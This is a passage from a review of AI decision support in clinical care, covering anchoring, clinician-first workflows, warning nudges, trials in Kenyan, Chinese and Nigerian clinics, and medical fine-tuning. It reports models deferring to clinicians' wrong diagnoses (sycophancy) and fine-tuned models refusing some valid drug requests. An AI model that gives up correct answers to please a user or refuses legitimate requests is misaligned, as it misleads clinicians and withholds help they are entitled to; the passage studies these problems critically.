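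A model can also judge between its own answer and a physician's, but it tends to favour its own. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), when the model was wrong and the physician was right, the model kept its earlier answer in about 70% of trials, whichever answer came first. When the model was right, it kept its answer in about 97%. At those rates, a model judging the 38 disagreements would settle about 27 correctly, for an overall accuracy of roughly 83%. That is more accurate than either the model or the physician alone, but the model would overrule the physician in about 10 of the 14 cases where she had caught its mistake.

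A disagreement is probably most useful as a prompt to look for new evidence. A scan of the breathless man's lungs would settle the matter, so his physician doesn't have to decide whose list is better.

### Assistants that criticise the clinician's plan

An assistant can also look for faults in the clinician's reasoning instead of only proposing a diagnosis. Everett and colleagues trace this idea to two papers from 1983. In one, Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted a consultation program to critique its users' plans. In the other, Miller described ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's management of a patient. The assistant built by Everett and colleagues both proposed diagnoses and critiqued the clinician's reasoning. Its comparison table listed every candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it, and brief comments on the evidence for and against it.

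The evidence that such critiques help is indirect. Everett and colleagues credit their results to the collaborative design, because physicians with ordinary GPT-4 had gained only about 2 points on the same vignettes in an earlier trial. Unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials, as did GPT-4 alone, which supports their view. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. A facilitator also showed participants in the later trial how to paste in the whole vignette, which would have helped with any version of GPT-4. No group used the customised assistant without its critiques, so their contribution is unknown.

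The assistant was also unreliable as a critic, leaving out the comparison table in 10% of clinician-first cases. A third of the clinician-first physicians entered nothing beyond the required text, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. All 14 who entered nothing more still changed at least one answer after reading the assistant's reply, so they hadn't ignored it.

Content steering is harder to avoid when the model critiques a plan, because it has to see the plan first. A model that has adopted the clinician's diagnosis is unlikely to challenge it. It would be safest for the model to record its own list of diagnoses before it receives the clinician's plan. It should also object selectively, because a clinician who receives objections to every plan can't tell which are serious.

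### Making clinicians stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The software might give advice only on request, or make the user wait while an answer loads. Fogliato and colleagues report that such designs improved people's decisions and reduced their reliance on AI. They describe mixed results for having people record their own answer before seeing the AI's. One study found that this reduced reliance on wrong advice, another found that it slightly improved predictions, and a third found no effect. Most of this research involved members of the public, who may have less knowledge to draw on than a physician when they pause to think.

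Forced reflection can also fail if it directs attention to the wrong question. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians answered each question before seeing advice from CORA, an assistant running on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They then had to judge whether each cited source supported the assistant's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct, and a reminder of this instruction appeared above every item. They could revise their own answer only after completing this step.

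Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They rarely gave up a right answer for wrong advice unless they thought a source supported the advice. When a source did seem to support it, they followed the wrong advice in most cases, even though they had formed their own view and examined the evidence.

When most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But every group rated sources, so the study can't show whether doing so made physicians more or less careful. Asking whether a source supports an answer may even anchor physicians more strongly to that answer, if anchoring works by bringing supporting facts to mind. It might be better to ask which finding the proposed diagnosis doesn't explain. In the breathlessness case, that could lead the physician back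 to the knee operation.

### Warnings beside the advice

The best direct evidence that a warning can help when advice is wrong comes from a new trial by the Lahore group that ran the earlier planted-error trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues report it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians judged six vignettes alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had training in AI, which hadn't been enough to protect participants in the earlier trial.

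One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a nudge, meaning a cue that influences a choice without restricting it. A reminder at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and below it was a numerical rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour.

According to the registry record from Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A general safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

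Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, so the benefit is about half as large as that loss. The comparison is rough because the newer trial, which tested the nudge, used a different model and had no group with error-free advice. That trial also can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the colours.

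The published abstract gives a single average for all six vignettes, which leaves open whether the nudge also made physicians reject more correct advice. The answer could decide whether it is worth using, because assistants in practice should be wrong much less than half the time. The table shows two possibilities that would both produce the trial's result:

| Effect of the nudge | If correct advice is unaffected | If physicians lose 5 points on correct advice |
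|---|---|---|
| On vignettes with flawed advice | +15.2 points | +20.2 points |
| On vignettes with correct advice | 0 | −5 points |
| Average in the trial (half the advice flawed) | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| Average in a clinic (one in ten flawed) | +1.5 points | −2.5 points |

If physicians reject correct advice more often, the nudge that helped in the trial could do harm in a clinic. The researchers should be able to tell from the trial's data whether physicians did this, since they know which three recommendations were altered.

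The colours may also work better on planted errors than on errors the models make themselves. The models that rated the recommendations had no part in the researchers' alterations, so they had a fair chance of detecting them. But GPT-5.1 may well rate its own mistakes as correct, and other models trained on similar text could make the same ones. The clinician would then see an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could make her less careful than if she saw no light.

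### What the remedies cost in time

Most of these remedies work by making clinicians do something extra, but few studies have timed them:

| Remedy | Time |
|---|---|
| Answering first, diagnostic vignettes (Everett and colleagues) | 688 seconds per case, against 631 for AI-first |
| Answering first, X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 189 seconds per image, against 191 for AI-first |
| Advice on request or after a delay | Longer, but Fogliato and colleagues give no figure |
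| Critique of the clinician's plan | Not timed separately |
| Accuracy reminder and colours | No published figure |

The 57-second difference in the physician trial could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six clinician-first participants who hadn't followed the instructions. For a physician who consulted an assistant about 15 patients a day, an extra 57 to 92 seconds per patient would add 14 to 23 minutes to the day. The X-ray study found no such added time, perhaps because radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start spent time thinking about it. But the radiologists' times ranged from about one minute per image to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real difference.

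Keeping the clinician's and the model's opinions separate should take about as long as having the clinician answer first, because the model can work while the clinician writes. A coloured light takes a second to read, but a red one helps only if the physician then spends longer on the case.

Clinicians may also resist the extra step. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI as less useful than the others did. In the physician trial, all six participants who didn't follow the procedure were in the clinician-first group, even though a facilitator was there to help. On a busy ward without a facilitator, more would probably skip it. A hospital could reserve the full procedure for cases where a missed diagnosis would be dangerous, but someone would have to recognise those cases before the assistant gave its opinion.

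## Do these effects appear in real care, and do they last?

Almost all the evidence on AI advice described so far comes from experiments in which no patient's health was at stake. Real care differs from a vignette in several ways, some of which should weaken anchoring and others strengthen it.

### How practice differs from a vignette

In practice, a clinician can collect new evidence. A physician who reads "heart failure" on her screen can go back to the breathless man, feel his calves and ask about recent operations. If the diuretic doesn't help, he will probably return. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own. While examining an infant, she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. She says she would have missed it "on any other day" and credits an AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she is right,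 the tool steered her well, but the sound and the specialist's examination were evidence that didn't depend on it.

A colleague's opinion should also weaken an anchor if the colleague forms it without reading the assistant's. A referral letter that repeats the assistant's diagnosis would anchor the colleague too, as the triage notes about heart failure may have done to their readers. Responsibility for a real patient could strengthen or weaken the effect. A physician who will have to answer for a missed clot has more reason to check the assistant's advice than a volunteer reading a vignette, but she may also find it safer to follow a written alert than to explain later why she overrode it.

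Time pressure should strengthen anchoring. The US vignette trials allowed an hour for up to six cases, whereas specialists in a Chinese trial described below usually spent about four minutes with each patient. Anchoring should also be stronger when physicians gather the information themselves. A physician who suspects heart failure asks mainly about the heart, and the assistant may then agree with her because it was given no evidence against that diagnosis.

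Clinicians also commit to a plan when they tell the patient about it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that an early design of Njeri's tool gave its advice when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was uncomfortable. This makes a clinician's first idea harder to change, so late advice from an assistant should have less influence, even when it is right.

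### A chatbot that prepares referrals

Between February and April 2025, Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini. Patients in two of the three groups chatted with PreA for about three and a half minutes, either alone or with help from staff. PreA then wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. The specialist read this report before meeting the patient, so the workflow was AI-first. In the third group, specialists saw only the patient's age and sex.

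Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. Seventy-two of them rated PreA as useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. One would expect anchoring when specialists look quickly at a suggested diagnosis and then hold a shorter consultation.

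The researchers looked for signs of it by training a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, to tell specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on the others. They had 576 notes of the first kind and 300 of the second, and kept a third of them for testing. They scored the classifier with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57 (P = 0.81). Precision is the share of notes labelled "assisted" that are assisted, and recall is the share of assisted notes that the classifier finds. Tossing a coin for each note would give a precision of 66% (576/876) and a recall of 50%, for an F1 of about 0.57. By this measure, the classifier was no better than guessing.

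This is fairly good evidence against wholesale copying, because a classifier would probably detect the recognisable wording and layout of pasted chatbot text. But specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which the researchers arranged to prevent pasting, so the result may not apply to products that place a draft inside the medical record.

The result also can't rule out influence in single cases. Suppose that among 100 breathless patients, the reports move ten diagnoses from a clot to heart failure and another ten from heart failure to a clot. Twenty patients now have a different diagnosis, but the notes as a whole still contain each diagnosis the same number of times, in the specialists' own words. The classifier would have very little difference to detect. Tao and colleagues also found no significant differences in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes,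 but replacing one diagnosis with another doesn't change the number of diagnoses.

The specialist's diagnosis matched PreA's in 66.7% of the assisted cases the researchers examined. Disagreement was rare, and in most of the remaining cases the specialist had left that part of the note blank. Some of the agreement must come from patients whose diagnosis was obvious. To measure how much came from seeing PreA's report, the researchers would have needed the third group to use PreA too, with the report hidden from the specialist.

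### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Njeri's tool, AI Consult, comments on what the clinician has already written, so it is closer to a clinician-first workflow. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finishes part of the record, she gets a green tick, a yellow bell she can open or ignore, or a red alert she has to acknowledge before continuing. She can reject any advice.

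From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, chosen at random. For the other half, it ran in the background and showed them nothing, much as the Spanish study of voice consultations hid its list. The two groups handled 20,589 and 18,990 visits. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from then rated a random sample of the records. The results for the main study period, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool, were:

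| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

(The error rates are approximate, worked out from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat.)

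OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement could be better documentation. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

Penda used the hidden alerts to measure how often clinicians changed course. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who had access to the alerts acted much like those who didn't. This was partly because the software was slow. Penda made it faster, had colleagues coach the users, and sent each clinician their rate of unresolved alerts and how it compared with their peers' rates. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

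How much the alerts steered clinicians in these clinics therefore depended on management as well as on the model. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so it had good reason to encourage clinicians to act on them. But when an employer ranks clinicians by their unresolved alerts, they also have a reason to give in to alerts that are wrong.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI Consult group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. In three of the seven, AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer alternative, for instance to a drug unsafe in early pregnancy. In another three, it had produced warnings that could have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these three patients was an infant who died early in the study, when the software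 didn't display red alerts reliably.

Raters still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final assessment of the diagnosis was a green tick. An error of omission is likely in such cases, because a clinician may take the tick as confirmation.

### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial designed to measure patient outcomes. It ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and again used GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

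Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the tool, but these numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

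Experts who read 2,000 of the notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult (odds ratios of about 1.7 for each). NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, presents this as better decision-making. But the software let clinicians copy suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

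### Responses to good and bad advice

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses. The experts rated 918 of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases.

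At most 42 of the 716 unjustified decisions were responses to bad advice, so clinicians' usual mistake was probably acting too little on good advice. This fits the US diagnosis trial, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored far below the model alone. But 42 alerts are too few to measure how readily clinicians follow bad advice, and a sample of red alerts leaves out patients for whom the tool wrongly stayed green.

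*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording how health workers respond to good and bad advice. In the study, 21 community health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. After writing each plan, the worker received comments from a language model and could revise it. A physician examined each patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so no patient's care depended on the model.

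The researchers used the physician's plan as the standard. They had GPT-5 judge whether each recommendation would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's or move it further away, and whether the worker followed it. Dividing the average number of recommendations followed by the average number made gives these rates:

| Recommendation about | Followed when it moved the plan closer | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
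|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Workers showed some judgement about prescriptions and advice, but almost none about tests. The overall difference is small partly because more than a third of the helpful recommendations concerned the history or examination, and workers rarely acted on those. Physicians in the Spanish voice study also seemed to move towards right and wrong suggestions by similar amounts. But the physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because a recommendation that differs from it may still be good medicine. The workers also knew that they wouldn't be treating the patients, and had been told in training to regard the model's comments as fallible.

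Workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The on-site physicians, who rated the plans without being told which was revised, saw little improvement. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, but tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

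Reviewers who hadn't met the patients saw more improvement than the physicians who had examined them. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians read the notes and judged that the share of plans with errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had examined these patients found a drop of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The academic physicians had more training and may have been right to value the changes, many of which concerned high blood pressure. But the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the Kenyan results on diagnosis and treatment errors, which also come from reading notes.

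Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether the model gave bad advice because workers had recorded too little. They reran the model with each worker's plan but the physician's description of the patient. Per 100 patients, test recommendations that agreed with the physician rose from about 37 to 47, and those that conflicted fell from about 49 to 42. Prescription recommendations hardly changed. What clinicians ask and write down therefore explains part of the bad advice they receive, but the model still made many unhelpful recommendations when it had the physician's description.

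### Learning from the tool or losing skill

Clinicians who use an assistant may get better at their work or come to depend on the assistant. Among Penda clinicians who saw the tool's alerts, the share of visits in which its first assessment of at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. Among the others, it stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, because the tool first assesses each part of the record before the clinician has seen any comment on that part. Clinicians may have learned to treat patients better, or only to write notes that avoid red assessments. The tool was also still running, so we can't tell from the study whether the improvement would last without it.

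The main evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use image-recognition software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies performed without this software in Poland. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before their clinics began using the software routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

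One explanation is that doctors used to the marks search less actively without them. But the study was observational, so it can suggest but not establish that AI use reduced skill. The patients, the doctors' workload or the choice of which procedures to do without AI could have changed over the same period.

Even if the loss is real, it matters only when the software is off. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, such software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1% while it was running. Suppose a clinic gains 9 points with the software on and loses 6 points with it off. It would still find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than 6/(9 + 6), or 40%, of procedures. (This assumes that assisted detection doesn't decline too as doctors lose practice.)

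These figures can't be applied to language models, because spotting a growth on a screen is a visual skill, whereas diagnosing breathlessness means recalling possible causes and deciding which questions would tell them apart. A physician who has an assistant list the causes gets less practice at recalling them, which could plausibly make her worse at diagnosing without it. She could also retain a false belief, like the participants in the imaginary-drug experiment who still believed the AI's useless labels after 60 patients.

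Researchers could test for lasting effects by measuring clinicians' unaided diagnoses before and after months of using an assistant, and comparing the change with that of colleagues who had no access to one. Penda could easily do part of this with its software. It could hide the alerts from some long-term users while the model kept running in the background, and count how often the model's first assessments turned red again.

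## Does high-stakes medical use need its own tuning?

Workflow changes and warnings do not change the model itself. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, the study that used the journal cases, argues that "a more effective path" is to change how models are trained. It adds that health systems will probably need a say in that training, so that models learn to form their own hypotheses and unlearn habits that please consumers but are dangerous in clinical work.

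Medicine-specific tuning can target either knowledge or behaviour, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. An assistant that has never learned that a knee replacement raises the risk of a clot lacks knowledge, and training on more medical text should help. If it lists a clot when given only the breathless man's findings but drops it when the physician mentions heart failure, it already has the knowledge, so more medical text might not help.

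### Ways to adapt a model

Writing a prompt is the shallowest way to adapt a model because it leaves the model's internal settings unchanged, but it can achieve a lot. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a prompting method called Medprompt took GPT-4 to 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, with no specialized medical training. Retrieval goes a little further by adding relevant passages from guidelines and journals to the prompt. This gives the model newer facts, but the model may be as deferential as before.

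Fine-tuning on examples of ideal replies changes the model, and so does preference tuning, which can use clinicians as raters instead of the public. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* describes Med42 v2, a medical model that learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Whether such a model becomes more useful to clinicians depends on who labelled the pairs and why they chose the answers they did.

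Developers can also use reinforcement learning against clinical rubrics. Physicians write criteria for a good reply to each case, and another model scores the replies against them. A rubric could give one point for asking about recent surgery and another for keeping a clot among the possible diagnoses after the physician has proposed heart failure. Training can then reward well-founded disagreement even if the physician in the conversation would have disliked it.

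A product's label doesn't reveal which of these methods its maker used. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) examines Doctorina, an integrated clinical product. Doctorina's source code shows that it sends each part of the work to one of several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5. These are general-purpose models, so Doctorina's medical specialization seems to come mostly from the software and instructions around them.

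### The argument for retraining

The case for giving medicine its own tuning has four premises:

1. Preference tuning for consumers rewards agreement.
2. Models carry this habit into conversations with clinicians.
3. Clinicians make worse decisions as a result.
4. Prompts and workflow can't remove the problem.

The evidence for the claim about consumer tuning is decent but mixed. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, since a model that assumes the user is right will seem more helpful. Reward models favour agreeing with a user's error on many questions, but they favoured the correction on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested. A developer could also fix a faulty reward for every user at once, without making a medical version.

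Models differ in whether they carry the habit into clinical conversations. In the journal cases, flawed notes lowered accuracy in most configurations, but Gemini 3 Pro, also a general-purpose model, lost almost none. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by buying a different model. But a model that copes with omissions in a clinician's notes may still give in to her arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 with a large reasoning allowance showed no significant loss of accuracy after flawed notes, yet it gave up a correct diagnosis in about 43% of runs when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

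The claim that clinicians decide worse as a result has the least support. Wrong advice misleads physicians, but in the trials that showed this most clearly, researchers had planted the errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians' scores rose even though the assistant often echoed the physicians. Scores might have risen more with an independent assistant, but nobody seems to have tested this by giving clinicians deferential and resistant versions of the same model.

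Prompts and workflow can remove much of the problem, although some potentially fatal advice got past the prompts in the journal cases. They also protect only the clinicians who use them. Many clinicians use consumer chatbots on their own phones, without a hospital prompt or a locked list of diagnoses. Changing the model's training would protect these clinicians only if the developer changed the consumer model, since a separate medical version wouldn't help those who never open it.

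So the premises support training models to resist errors better, but they give much less support to a separate line of models for medicine.

### Refusing illogical drug requests

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of behavioural tuning in a medical setting. It asked models to write text that treated a drug's generic and brand names as two different drugs, for example by explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The group's earlier work had shown that the models could match these names almost perfectly, so a model that complied was failing to use information it had.

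The researchers tested 50 drug pairs on five models that newer ones have since replaced. They then added two hints to the prompt, telling the model it was allowed to refuse and reminding it to recall the facts about the drugs first.

| Model | Didn't comply with the plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
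| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 of 50 | 33 of 50, without the correct explanation |

The hints nearly solved the problem for the larger models. But Chen and colleagues point out that they don't scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall. A physician who knew that would probably not have made the request.

The researchers then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 illogical requests about drugs. They paired requests without hints with the kind of reply that models gave when they had the hints, so the training taught the models to behave as if the hints were always there. They tested the tuned models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training set. GPT-4o-mini refused all 100, up from 12 before tuning, and gave the correct reason in 79. Llama 3 8B refused 99, up from 30, and gave the correct reason in 70. Results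 were similar for singers, writers and places with two names, so the models had learned something more general than a list of drugs. Their scores on ten tests of general and medical knowledge barely changed.

The tuned models also refused some valid requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 and Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues don't consider this over-rejection because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic, but that seems too generous. If one request in 100 were illogical, a model that refused at GPT-4o-mini's rates would correctly refuse that one and wrongly refuse about 25 others. The true rate is uncertain with only 20 requests (the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's refusals is about 11% to 47%), but the knowledge tests did not reveal the problem at all.

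The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can greatly change a model's behaviour without adding medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the same method would work in a diagnostic dispute. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are always the same drug, whereas a physician who argues for heart failure is sometimes right, and a model that had learned only to refuse wouldn't help her.

### Medical tools against general-purpose models

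Two recent comparisons of medical tools with general-purpose models reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the general-purpose models were better. A revised version, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant built on a widely used medical reference work.

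EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with scoring criteria written by physicians. The general-purpose models scored between 77.0% and 88.0% and the medical tools about 62%.

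One reviewer wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the paper's first version contained "fundamental flaws". Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, explains that the reviewers' main worry was that general-purpose models had already seen the test answers in training. The researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from physicians. Three of 12 physicians judged each answer without knowing its source, and the general-purpose models again did better.

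Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026 and showed specialists in the relevant field two anonymous answers side by side. The table gives each system's win difference for accuracy, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost:

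| System | Win difference for accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points (18.4 to 30.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points (−9.3 to 6.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points (−9.5 to 5.3) |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points (−29.1 to −13.3) |

The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues report that the real questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. Each study therefore used questions that clinicians had chosen to ask the winning side's product. How the answers were judged probably mattered too. OpenEvidence did far worse than GPT on HealthBench when a panel of AI models scored the answers, but physicians who compared answers to a sample of HealthBench questions preferred OpenEvidence.

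Both studies also face questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence claims that the *Nature Medicine* researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product and didn't disclose this. Eric Oermann, who led the research, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. In the other study, OpenEvidence emailed the survey and collected the data, though an independent statistician analyzed it. Of the 12,000 physicians contacted, 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and about half of these had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence still led among those without an account, but by a smaller margin.

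Neither comparison isolates the effect of tuning, because the products also differ in their underlying models, sources, instructions and layout. Comparing a medical model with the general-purpose model it came from is more informative. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on text from real clinical practice, found that most medical models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on journal articles, which don't resemble patients' records.

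MedGemma, which Google built from its Gemma 3 models, has done better. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested models on 3,076 medical exam questions, and the MedGemma version with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat two larger general-purpose models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. Medical training seems to help small models most, and a hospital might want to run these cheaply on its own computers. The advantage is less clear for care plans, which clinicians ask about more often than diagnoses. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma scored 87.4% on multiple-choice questions, one of the highest results, but 81.7% on management plans, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

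All these tests measure the quality of answers, so they can't show whether a medical tool is harder to mislead than a general-purpose model when a clinician has the wrong idea.

### Telling a model that it is a physician

A one-sentence prompt can also change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, added a line such as "You are an Emergency Department physician" to the instructions of five medically tuned models. The models decided whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 descriptions of more routine complaints.

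The emergency role raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones, probably because it made models send more people to hospital. That is usually right for a suspected stroke but usually wrong for a sore throat. Average accuracy over all the cases improved only modestly, and reporting only that average would hide the drop on routine cases.

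Instructions about temperament were even less reliable. When the researchers told HuatuoGPT-o1-72B to be a cautious physician, it labelled 72% of cases as emergencies, compared with 69% when they told it to be bold. MedGemma, however, sent more patients to emergency care when told to be bold. "Cautious" may be ambiguous, since a physician can be cautious about missing a stroke or about wasting a hospital bed. In any case, medical training hadn't made these models' judgements stable.

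### What should the target be?

Before developers tune a model for medicine, someone has to decide what it should do when the right action depends on values. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice in emergency triage. A model that advises patients has to estimate the probability that someone needs emergency care, and also weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip to hospital. The paper expresses this trade-off as a cost ratio, R. If R is 10, a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

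The ratio determines when to refer. If the probability of an emergency is p, keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × R, and referring has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referring is better when:

p > 1/(1 + R)

A model should refer anyone whose risk is above about 9% if R is 10, or above 50% if R is 1. Suppose the breathless man has a 6% risk of a clot. Two assistants with the same medical knowledge could give him opposite advice. One that treats a missed clot as ten times as bad as a needless scan would advise against scanning him, while one with a ratio of 20 would recommend it, because its threshold is just under 5%.

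Yamin and colleagues recovered each model's hidden ratio by asking for the probability of an emergency in one query and a recommendation in another. Their cases came from a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, which had caught only 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. Given the same cases with no stated priority, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100% of emergencies and wrongly referred 12–28% of other patients. All the models were good at ranking patients by risk, including GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used at the time. For a randomly chosen pair of one emergency and one non-emergency, each model had at least a 95% chance of rating the emergency as riskier.

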